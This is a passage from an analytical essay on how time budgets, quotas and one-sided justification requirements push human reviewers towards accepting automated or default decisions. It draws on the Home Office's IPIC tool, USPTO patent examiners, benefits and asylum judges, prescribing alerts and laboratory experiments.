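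One solution is for the employer to plant cases in which the software's answer is deliberately wrong and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the software makes. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted cases, or they will check only those.

Yin and colleagues assume that effort is a burden to reviewers but do not limit their time. A reviewer with no spare time cannot respond to an audit by checking more cases, and can only miss the quota or shift attention to the kinds of case that auditors tend to pick. If auditors recheck overrides more often than agreements, the audit itself gives reviewers a reason to agree with the automated decision.

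### Where the model fails

Cases differ in difficulty, and reviewers can partly tell which ones deserve a check. Suppose a reviewer can divide the cases at a glance into two halves, one of which contains 80% of the errors. A reviewer who spends the four-minute budget on that half catches about 63% of all errors, compared with 43% from checking at random. This improvement depends on wrong recommendations looking suspicious.

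Skill makes an even larger difference. A reviewer who can do the same check in three minutes instead of six can check 95% of cases within the budget and catch 76% of the errors. The same quota can therefore let a specialist review almost every case while a new colleague approves nearly half by default. In this calculation, performance changes gradually with skill, but Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) showed in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that behaviour can also change abruptly. In their model, an arbitrarily small difference in the ability to verify AI output can lead one worker to check it and another to rationally hand over the task and check nothing.

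The inequality also assumes that an override takes longer than agreement, which is sometimes false. Newman argued that a judge can often reverse a ruling on a single point but has to answer every major claim of the losing side to affirm it. He gave examples of reversals that took 3 to 7 pages and affirmances that took 20 to 35, though he chose the examples himself. Similarly, a reviewer of a claim or a court file may be able to reject a request at once because a signature is missing, but has to check every other requirement to approve it properly.

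However, Newman compared an override with a careful agreement. A reviewer short of time can also agree without checking, which is usually quicker than either. When overrides are quick, a tight time budget may reduce careful agreements more than overrides, and the override rate can stay the same while default approval becomes more common.

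## Manuals and screen designs: disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

Software manuals list the steps in an override but seldom how many minutes it takes. One of the best-documented examples comes from the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration. Its enforcement staff use a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches their records and recommends which action to consider next for a migrant.

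### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

IPIC uses fixed rules, not machine learning. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a freedom of information dispute about the program, quotes the Home Office's account of how it works. Each "business rule" includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions. The program applies the rule to as many records as possible, and managers narrow the results to suit their priorities. Officials then receive the remaining cases in order of priority. An official accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.

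According to the training guides that the Home Office has released, an official can accept by clicking one button, but to reject must write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reasons. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International, a British campaign group, argued in its article *Automating the hostile environment* that this design pushes officials towards accepting. It asked what would stop officials with "punishing targets" and backlogs from rubber-stamping. The group gave no figures for the targets or the backlogs.

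The written explanation supports this argument better than the time limits do. A short period for changing an acceptance makes a hasty click harder to correct, but it might also lead an unsure official to reject, because a rejection is easier to take back.

The comparison also leaves out a later step. The Home Office told the ICO that accepting a recommendation does not by itself carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. If entering the action takes two minutes and explaining a rejection takes one, rejecting is quicker overall for an official who does both. But the official still saves time by accepting if a colleague enters the action, or if managers count only cleared recommendations. The extra step also gives someone a second chance to notice a mistake, though the person entering an approved action may assume that someone has already checked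 it.

A related program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, helps officials decide every three months whether a migrant on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes how officials accept or reject the program's recommendation, which is usually to keep the tag or replace it with a tracking device the person carries. The program also calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time on the ankle tag. According to the group, no human meaningfully reviews that score. If so, an official could examine the recommendation carefully without the score ever being checked.

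### The Home Office's position and the complaint

The Home Office says that its staff make the decisions, that it encourages them to reject inappropriate recommendations, and that it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also says that IPIC only suggests which case to work on next and never whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International replies that the training materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens.

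Both sides could be right about the review itself. A manual can encourage officials to disagree while the screen makes disagreeing slower. The Home Office could also have no target for acceptances but still have one for the number of cases cleared, which would make a slow rejection form matter. Neither side has published the figures that would settle the question, such as how often officials reject recommendations or how many of the accepted ones were wrong. The Home Office checks a random sample of data from its rules every year, which could reveal a faulty rule but not whether the official who accepted a recommendation had read the file.

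In its 2024 notice, the ICO accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. But it was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and it decided that publishing them would probably help people evade immigration controls. It did not examine how officials review recommendations in practice.

Privacy International asked the regulator to do that on 18 August 2025, in a formal complaint about both programs. It argued that human review was so limited that some decisions might count as fully automated, which British data protection law restricts. It also called the one-sided demand for reasons a "design nudge" that was unfair to migrants. The group wants an order stopping the Home Office from using personal data in either program or, failing that, an order requiring the department to comply with the law.

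Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating, but quoted no statement from it. The regulator does not appear to have published a decision since, and Privacy International's page about the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, lists no outcome. In October 2026, Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026) still listed IPIC among the tools that the Home Office was trying out or using. The delay may have little to do with the merits of the complaint. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (June 2026) reported that critics were accusing the regulator of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints.

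The regulator has been less willing to accept such descriptions from employers. Many had said their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the regulator found that often no person was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. To apply the same test to IPIC, the regulator would need evidence of what officials do before they click.

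### Why organisations ask only for reasons to reject

Many workplaces have a similar imbalance. American patent examiners have to give reasons for rejecting an application but not for allowing one, some content moderators need two steps to remove a post and four to demote it, and doctors at Cigna could paste in ready-made wording to confirm a denial. There are good reasons for such designs, and an employer can adopt them without wanting reviewers to agree carelessly.

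If an official accepts a recommendation from IPIC, the Home Office can partly explain the decision by looking up the rule that produced the recommendation. If the official rejects it, a colleague who opens the file a year later, or a lawyer who has to defend the decision, won't know why unless the official wrote down the reason. The record of an acceptance still doesn't show whether the official considered anything the rule left out, such as a recent illness.

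Employers also have reason to distrust overrides. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that had introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The more often managers overrode the test by hiring lower-ranked applicants over higher-ranked ones, the sooner their hires tended to leave, which suggests that many of the overrides reflected poor judgment or personal preference. A company with such results could sensibly ask managers to give written reasons for their overrides, which would also help it find out whether they were treating similar applicants differently.

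Reviewers' reasons for disagreeing can also help improve the software. If fifty officials reject recommendations from the same rule and tick the same box, the rule probably has a fault. Free text is harder to count, but it can reveal problems that the designers didn't anticipate when they chose the boxes. However, a hurried reviewer may tick the first box the screen will accept, and one who avoids the form by agreeing provides no information.

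Asking reviewers to explain approvals as well as rejections would take much more of their time. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95 recommendations out of 100 and needs a minute to write each reason. Explaining only the five rejections takes five minutes. Explaining every decision takes 100 minutes, a quarter of the time available at four minutes per case. For most of the approvals, the reviewer would probably write little more than that they agree.

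Asking reviewers for reasons only when they reject a decision is a sensible way to keep records, but it becomes a problem when the organisation also measures their speed. An employer could keep the record and remove much of the pressure by not counting the time reviewers spend writing explanations, although the writing would still take effort.

### Judges in Kentucky

Having to give a reason for disagreeing was not enough to make judges in Kentucky agree. A law passed there in 2011 required them to consider a risk score when deciding on bail, which determines whether a defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default was release without payment, and judges had to give a reason to depart from it.

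In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from the state. The law markedly changed how judges set bail, but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial. These changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Failures to appear in court and crimes committed before trial also rose, so some of the judges' resistance may have been reasonable.

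The law changed several things at once, so Stevenson's results can't isolate the effect of requiring reasons. They do show that requiring reasons doesn't guarantee lasting agreement. Agreement may not have lasted because the requirement took too little effort to matter. Writing "flight risk" takes a judge a few seconds, much less time than an official needs to complete a form. Or judges may have had more to fear from agreeing, since a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public criticism, while few people will notice a defendant who stayed in jail unnecessarily.

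Alex Albright found evidence for the second explanation in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which compared Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommendations to be lenient made judges more lenient in borderline cases, beyond any effect of the risk score itself. Albright suggests this was because judges could put some of the blame for a bad outcome on the recommendation. Reviewers may therefore agree with software because agreeing protects them from blame, even if they have plenty of time and do not think the software is especially accurate.

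In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright looked at who lost out from the overrides. Judges were more likely to depart from the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. This supports requiring people to explain overrides, but it also suggests that explanations alone do not stop unequal treatment, since the judges were already supposed to give them.

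### Prescribing alerts

Drug warnings in hospitals are a harder test of automation bias, because doctors often disagree with them. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the program may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it reacts badly with another medicine. Many systems ask for a reason if the doctor goes ahead. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed research on these alerts in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings.

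Clinicians were often right to override the warnings. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts. Reviewers checked a sample of these overrides and judged about 53% of them appropriate. If the sample was typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts.

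Dismissing an alert is often quicker than following it, which may explain why these figures seem to contradict the idea that people agree more when they have to justify disagreeing. The doctor has already chosen a drug when the warning appears. Going ahead takes a click and perhaps a stock reason, whereas following the advice means finding another drug, working out the dose and entering a new order. People who chose the quicker option would therefore dismiss these alerts but agree in IPIC, where agreeing is quicker. People who followed machines out of trust would agree in both settings.

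The two settings differ in other ways, however. Doctors form their own view before they see the alert, while officials see the recommendation first. Doctors also see many irrelevant warnings and may learn to ignore them all. A better comparison would keep the advice the same and change only the effort needed to refuse it.

Two randomised trials by Brian Strom and colleagues, both published in 2010, come close to this. They tested warnings about warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In *Randomized Clinical Trial of a Customized Electronic Alert Requiring an Affirmative Response*, some clinicians had to respond actively to a warning about combining warfarin with certain painkillers, while others saw a standard warning that they could pass over. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the warnings that required a response and 28% of the standard ones, so requiring a response made no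 useful difference.

The other trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, tested a warning about prescribing warfarin with an antibiotic. The small extra step in the first trial had changed nothing, but this warning was much harder to get past. Clinicians followed it 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had experienced delays in treatment they needed.

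A very small extra step can affect a decision when the person has no strong view. *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options* (Patel, Day and colleagues, 2016) describes an American health system that made the cheaper generic version of each drug the default. Doctors who wanted the brand-name version had to tick a box. The share of generic prescriptions rose from 75% to 98%. Most doctors probably had little reason to insist on a brand, as the two versions contain the same active ingredient. A tired reviewer with only a faint doubt about a claim may likewise accept the automated decision, even though a doctor who is sure of a prescription clicks through a warning.

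### Experiments that required reasons or corrections

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that people disagree less when disagreeing takes more work. In the study, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Some only had to flag wrong suggestions, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. They did not find the AI's suggestions more persuasive, so the extra work is the most likely explanation. Correcting a suggestion is different from writing a justification, but a person who notices an error can avoid either task by not reporting it.

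The participants were not professional reviewers, and accepting a wrong label harmed nobody. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in real workplaces, with 248 clinicians at 47 American practices. In one group of practices, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that it does not treat, such as a cold, were prompted to type a justification, which became part of the patient's record. If they left it blank, the record showed that no justification had been given.

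Inappropriate prescriptions in these practices fell from 23.2% of the relevant visits to 5.2%. In practices without any of the trial's interventions they fell from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the requirement accounts for a reduction of about seven percentage points. The extra agreement was beneficial because the trial covered only illnesses for which antibiotics were the wrong treatment. If the advice had been bad, the same requirement might have been just as effective at getting people to follow it.

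It is unclear how much of the reduction came from the effort of typing. Clinicians could avoid typing by leaving the box empty, and they knew that colleagues might read the record. Many may have changed their prescriptions because they did not want to sign a weak excuse. Requiring a reason can therefore produce agreement both by taking up time and by exposing the person to criticism. Pausing the time limit while the person writes would remove the time pressure but not the exposure to criticism.

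### Making people answer for their decisions

Exposure to criticism can also make people check the machine more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students performed a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. The researchers told some of them that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than those who were not accountable. Accountability for response time did not bring the same improvement, so workplaces that question reviewers mainly about their speed may not see it either.

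In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have led them to check more, or careful pilots may have been more likely to report feeling responsible.

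In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of psychological research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that people think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to justify a decision to someone whose opinion they do not know. If they know what that person wants to hear, they tend to adopt the same view instead of thinking the decision through.

A form that requires reasons only for rejections strongly hints to reviewers which answer their managers prefer. It also holds them accountable for disagreeing, whereas the students in the flight simulator were accountable for being wrong. An IPIC official has to write ten explanations for correctly rejecting ten recommendations, but none for wrongly accepting them.

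## Natural experiments: patent examiners and benefits judges under quotas

Few employers will cut the time of randomly chosen reviewers, so researchers look for natural experiments. The best one comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them.

A patent examiner's default is to grant the patent, because of a legal presumption, and a benefits judge's default is the outcome that is easier to reach. Neither was checking a machine's advice, so their decisions can be evidence of how a shortage of time affects review, but not of how much trust in software adds to that effect.

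### How patent examiners get their hours

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and whether a specialist would have found it obvious. To do this, the examiner searches the "prior art", the earlier patents and publications that might already describe the invention or something close to it. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements. As Frakes and Wasserman explain in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), an examiner who cannot state a reason to reject an application must grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, including the search, any written rejection and exchanges with the applicant.

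The hours allowed depend on the technology and on the examiner's grade on the General Schedule (GS), the federal pay scale. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15%, because the office expects senior staff to work faster. The office enforces the hours through a quota of work credits, which it strongly encourages examiners to meet every two weeks.

### Separating time from experience

Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their careers, because comparing senior examiners with junior ones would be misleading if those who stay and win promotion have always been more generous, as they may have been. They matched staff records for about 9,000 examiners to more than a million applications that the office finished processing between 2002 and 2012, and measured how each examiner's decisions changed after a promotion. Supervisors assigned applications more or less at random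 within small teams, so promotion should not have brought an examiner better inventions. As a check, the researchers looked at the applicant's size and earlier foreign filings, which examiners cannot influence, and found that neither changed much with the examiner's grade.

Promoted examiners are also more experienced. But people spend different lengths of time in each grade, so examiners with the same experience can be allotted different hours. When individuals are followed over time, each calendar year adds exactly one year of experience, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. To separate them, the researchers grouped experience into two-year blocks, which assumes that an examiner behaves similarly in, say, the fourth and fifth years.

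The table gives the hours allowed in a simple field and a complex one, and the percentage-point rise in the grant rate since GS-7.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise after adjusting for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
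| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial authority to sign | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

As examiners' time roughly halved, their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The average grant rate over the whole period was 68%.

Between promotions, grant rates eventually fell. The rate jumped when an examiner reached GS-14 and then declined, and from the ninth year in that grade it was more than five percentage points lower than at the start. Frakes and Wasserman think that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, until the next promotion cuts the time they have to do so. Higher pay is an unlikely explanation for the jumps, because examiners also get raises within a grade, without losing any hours, and their grant rates did not keep climbing with those raises.

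Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as a cause. The two most senior promotions in the table let examiners sign off some or all of their own work, and they may grant patents carelessly when nobody checks. Grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision, but the researchers accept that supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks.

### Less searching and weaker patents

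The kinds of rejection that examiners wrote help to distinguish the effect of too little time from the effect of too little supervision. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes longer than other rejections because the examiner usually has to find several earlier documents and explain why a specialist would have combined them. Between GS-7 and GS-14, obviousness fell by about five percentage points as a share of the grounds for rejection, from an average of 45%. Other kinds of rejection levelled off instead of falling. Examiners who had only become lazy under lighter supervision would have less reason to cut back on the slowest kind in particular.

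Examiners also seem to have searched less. In granted patents, the share of cited earlier documents found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by about five percentage points, or two after adjusting for experience. Frakes and Wasserman call this a crude measure of searching. It also covers only granted applications, and promoted examiners granted more of them.

The extra patents were not necessarily mistakes, since junior examiners may have been too strict. To test this, the researchers took about 172,000 American patents whose inventors had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which use similar standards but spend more on each application. On average, 44% won approval from both foreign offices, but patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to do so than those granted at GS-7. Since examiners were granting more patents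 while the average quality fell, the additional ones must have been worse than the rest. Foreign decisions are an imperfect standard, so this result casts doubt on the additional patents but doesn't prove that a court would cancel them.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. Out of every 100 applications, 46 would fail, compared with 32 at the existing hours. If all 46 should fail, examiners working the existing hours stop only about 70% of the applications they should. The true shortfall may be smaller, because this estimate does not adjust for experience.

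### Why hurried examiners do not simply reject

Frakes and Wasserman expect time pressure to produce more grants on balance. They concede that some examiners short of time may instead write vague, poorly researched rejections, which would mean errors in both directions if many did so. But an allowance "essentially requires no justification", so even a weak rejection takes longer to write. The applicant can also answer a weak rejection easily, which brings the file back for more work. Weak rejections can also lead to appeals or criticism in a performance review.

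The patent office's credit system supports the point about files coming back. According to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, examiners earn 1.25 credits for a first decision and at most half a credit for each later step. Examiners complained that applicants respond to a rejection by rewriting their claims almost completely, which leaves the examiner a few hours to assess what is nearly a new invention. An examiner who allows an application at the start avoids this later work, which earns less credit.

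The rise in grant rates shows that time pressure pushed examiners more towards granting than rejecting overall. Weak rejections could still have been common, because hurried examiners could have written more of them while also granting more patents. An inventor who deserved a patent may have lost time and legal fees to a careless rejection that the statistics record only as an eventual grant.

Patent examination also fits the time-budget inequality, which limits how many rejections a reviewer can make because each takes longer than an approval. But examiners change how they search as well as how many rejections they write, so a lack of time to write rejections only partly explains their behaviour.

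### Money and backlogs

The USPTO has its own reasons to prefer granting patents. In her Senate testimony, *Promoting the Useful Arts* (2019), Wasserman pointed out that more than half of its patent budget came from fees that only successful applicants pay. Rejected applicants can also file again as often as they like, so a rejection may add to the backlog. She and Frakes had earlier found that when backlogs grew and money was short, grant rates rose more in fields where rejected applicants tended to reapply.

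In this way, a backlog can lead to approvals even if no one shortens a review. But this mechanism cannot easily explain the effect of promotions, because the office's finances do not change when one examiner moves up a grade.

### Drug patents and the cost of more time

In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), Frakes and Wasserman tested the explanation more closely by comparing patents on a drug's active ingredient with "secondary" patents on features such as a slow-release version. Examiners can search for a chemical structure quite easily, but deciding whether a new way of delivering a known drug is obvious takes broader searching and more judgment. Having less time should therefore harm the review of secondary patents more.

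The researchers compared patents granted in the year before and the year after a promotion. Among secondary patents, the share whose matching European application also succeeded fell by 9.7 percentage points, from about 86%. For active-ingredient patents, it fell by 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The drop for secondary patents was also larger when the examiner could not have seen the European office's search report, so access to that report apparently made up for some of the lost time.

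Evidence also comes from a change unrelated to promotion. In 2010 the office gave every examiner, regardless of rank, two more hours per application, and the quality of secondary drug patents then improved on the researchers' measures. This evidence would be weaker on its own because the office also changed its credit system and performance appraisals that year.

Scholars also disagree about whether giving examiners more time would be worth the money. The legal scholar Mark Lemley had argued that the patent office was "rationally ignorant" because few patents matter commercially, so it is cheaper to let courts examine those few closely. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) replied with estimates where Lemley had to rely on assumptions. Wasserman told the Senate that, by their estimates, doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year in staff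 and save $904 million, made up of $491 million in federal lawsuits, $112 million in disputes before the office's own appeal board and $301 million in applicants' costs. She added that they had found no evidence that more time led examiners to refuse valid patents.

Most of the savings would go to companies, while the patent office would have to pay the $660 million. It could therefore make sense for the office to keep examinations short even if longer ones would benefit the economy as a whole.

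### Higher quotas and AI search tools

Before the recent changes, a 2019 review had led to an average increase of about 9% in examiners' time, according to GAO's 2025 report. The number of decisions that failed the patent office's quality checks later fell by 27%, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in 2023, but the office had not rigorously tested whether the extra time was the cause. Its officials argued that adding more time would bring diminishing returns.

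The auditors also held focus groups with nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners. In most groups, examiners said that they often did not finish a thorough search. One called asking for extra time "a cardinal sin". In every group, examiners spoke of working unpaid hours or during leave to meet the quota. If many do so, the official hours understate the time spent on an application, and a promotion may reduce that time by less than it reduces the official hours. Each hour actually lost would then have a larger effect than the published estimates suggest.

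In October 2025 the office raised the quota. A "fully successful" rating now requires 100% of the production goal instead of 95%, according to USPTO's slides on the new rules, *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). A GS-14 examiner has to produce 1.35 times as much as a GS-12, so an application worth 24 hours at the GS-12 rate now leaves a GS-14 17.8 hours, down from 18.7 under the 95% standard. The office also stopped giving examiners an hour for every interview with an applicant. They now get one hour of interview time per new or renewed application and need a supervisor's approval for more.

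The same rules also require supervisors to check more work. They must now review at least four decisions per examiner in depth each quarter, up from two, and briefly check every first decision from senior examiners before it goes out. Whether this offsets the higher quota depends partly on how much time supervisors have. Robertson (2025), in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow*, reported that some examiners expected quality to slip.

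A year later, GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026) reported that the backlog had fallen from about 838,000 applications in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026, but average waits for a final decision had grown by 11%. The office had also cut training, and 7.6% of examiners were leaving each year. The auditors warned that the measures put examination quality at risk, but it is too early to compare the office's decisions with foreign ones, as Frakes and Wasserman did.

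The office hopes that AI will save time. Its search system can find documents similar to an application, and examiners had used such features for more than 1.3 million searches by September 2023. But in the office's surveys, examiners said that the available tools made their work take longer. The office counted how often examiners used the tools but had not checked whether the tools helped them find better prior art.

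The USPTO has since tested an automated search before examination begins. Its *automated search pilot program* sends applicants a notice listing up to ten documents in order of relevance, according to Borella (2026). Applicants may change their applications but do not have to respond. Few had taken part by April 2026, when IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026) reported 169 requests and 76 acceptances. The acting head of patents, Barry Schindler, also wants to give examiners AI agents, which he has said could shorten the review process to one year, according to Graham's *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (2026).

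A ranked list of documents could lead to default approval, even though it doesn't recommend granting or refusing a patent, if an examiner stops searching after the tenth document and the important one is not among those ten. A good list would help a hurried examiner, as the European search reports apparently did with drug patents, unless the office raises the quota enough to use up the time the list saves.

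### Disability judges

When the Social Security Administration denies someone disability benefits, that person can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but decides cases independently. In 2007 the agency asked each judge to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. A judge working 2,000 hours a year would have about three to four hours per case to review the file, hold the hearing and reach a decision.

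The judges' union sued over the target, arguing in Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin (2015) that it pushed judges towards granting benefits. Judges have to explain a denial carefully because the claimant can appeal. A claimant who wins has no reason to challenge the result, and the agency does not usually send a lawyer to argue against the claim.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit. It treated the target as a change in working conditions, which federal employees have to challenge through the civil service system. It distinguished an incidental effect on outcomes from an agency's attempt to control how judges decided. The court therefore never had to determine whether the target had raised the number of grants.

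Figures for individual judges cannot settle the question either. The best-known high-volume judge, David Daugherty of West Virginia, decided more than 1,200 cases in fiscal year 2010 and granted benefits in all but four, as The Wall Street Journal reported in 2011. He later admitted taking money from a lawyer whose clients won, so his record is not strong support for the union's position. Honest judges may also decide many cases because they are generous, rather than the reverse. Testing whether workload affects generosity would require following the same judges as their targets changed, as Frakes and Wasserman did with examiners.

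Other officials had already refused these claimants benefits, so judges who granted them were overriding an earlier decision. If the union was right, haste led judges to do this more often.

### Asylum cases

American immigration judges, who decide many asylum claims, had a similar target. From October 2018, the Justice Department expected each judge to complete 700 cases a year and to have fewer than 15% of decisions sent back on appeal. It suspended these measures in 2021. Asylum applicants have to prove their claims, so a judge who stops reviewing early may be more likely to refuse. But either side can appeal, so it is less clear than in disability hearings which outcome saves work. The government also narrowed the grounds for asylum in 2018, so simply comparing grant rates before and after the target would not separate the effects of the two changes.

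An earlier reform of asylum appeals comes closer to default approval. In 2002 the Justice Department told the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, to clear a large backlog. Many cases went to one board member instead of three, and that member could uphold a decision without writing an opinion. This made agreeing with the judge quicker and, as with a patent examiner's allowance, almost no explanation was needed. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that asylum applicants won a much smaller share of their appeals after the change.

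The department shrank the board at the same time, and the members who left had tended to be more sympathetic to immigrants, which could account for part of the fall. Many of the people who lost then appealed to the federal courts, so the board's hurried review increased the workload of judges there. Huang used this surge in appeals to study overworked judges.

### What carries over to software recommendations

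Patent examiners approved more applications when they had less time. They had no automated decision to defer to, and little reason to trust applicants, who want a patent and pay lawyers to ask for one. Time pressure can therefore lead reviewers to approve by default even without automation bias.

The direction of the effect should carry over wherever agreeing with the software takes less work than disagreeing. If confirming a denial is quicker than overturning it, an insurance reviewer would deny more claims under a tighter quota, even though the same pressure leads patent examiners to grant more patents. The size of the effect is much less certain. Examiners lost a few hours from a review that remained long, whereas a content moderator may have only seconds. Cutting a 20-second review by a tenth might do more damage, or it might change little because the moderator was already checking almost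 nothing.

Patent examiners sometimes review something like a recommendation. About 8,500 applications a year reach the USPTO after another country's patent office has found claims in them acceptable. Examiners allow these applications at the first decision about twice as often as others. The inventions may be better, the foreign examiner may have done useful work, or the American examiner may be relying on the earlier approval. In October 2025 the USPTO cut the credit for such an application from 2 to 1.5, so examiners now have about a quarter less time for it. If they begin to allow more of these applications without a similar rise for others, and later challenges show that the additional patents are weak, that would be much closer to a test of how quotas affect people who check a recommendation.

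## Laboratory experiments: time pressure and reliance on machine advice

Patent examiners had less time after each promotion, but no software was proposing their decisions. In a laboratory, researchers can give people the same kinds of cases and the same quality of advice, and vary only the time they have. Because the researchers know which advice is wrong, they can also measure directly how often people notice the errors.

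According to *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, Rice and Keller (2009) found that people under time pressure complied more with a diagnostic aid, a program that helps its user find targets. When participants had plenty of time, they often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, but under time pressure they did at least as well as the aid.

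In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) then varied the aid's reliability in a simulated drone task. Participants again depended on the aid more when they had less time. This improved their results if the aid was highly reliable and worsened them if it was not.

### When more agreement improves decisions

An invented example shows why. Suppose that people with plenty of time accept 80% of correct recommendations and 40% of incorrect ones, and that a time limit raises these rates to 90% and 70%. Each case has two possible answers, so rejecting a correct recommendation is always an error. Each column covers 100 cases.

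| | Accurate software, ample time | Accurate software, short time | Poor software, ample time | Poor software, short time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 | 81 | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 | 7 | 20 | 35 |
| Overall agreement | 76% | 88% | 60% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 84 | 70 | 60 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

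The time limit makes people agree more often with both the accurate and the poor software. This leads to six more correct decisions with the accurate software and ten fewer with the poor software. At these acceptance rates, hurrying people improves their decisions if more than three-quarters of the recommendations are right.

However, the detection rate halves either way. If accurate software recommends that an insurer deny claims, hurried reviewers would make fewer mistakes overall but let more wrongful denials through. The mistakes they avoided would be wrongful approvals, so the time limit would benefit the insurer and harm some patients.

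### Agreement with bad advice under a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues found a clear rise in agreement with bad advice. Participants recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules to each alien's symptoms. The software recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Participants scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for an acceptable one.

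In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers. One timer counted down the session, and another counted down a suggested 60 seconds per alien, although participants could take longer. The table compares people who saw the software's recommendation alongside each case with people who had no software.

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case, with advice | 76 | 41 |
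| Agreement with wrong or inferior advice | 41% | 59% |
| Average score, with advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Average score, without advice | 0.66 | 0.51 |

People who were timed accepted many more of the software's mistakes, but their scores hardly fell. Those without the software did much worse when hurried, so the advice offset most of the harm from time pressure. Some people who accepted bad advice might have chosen the wrong medicine even without it.

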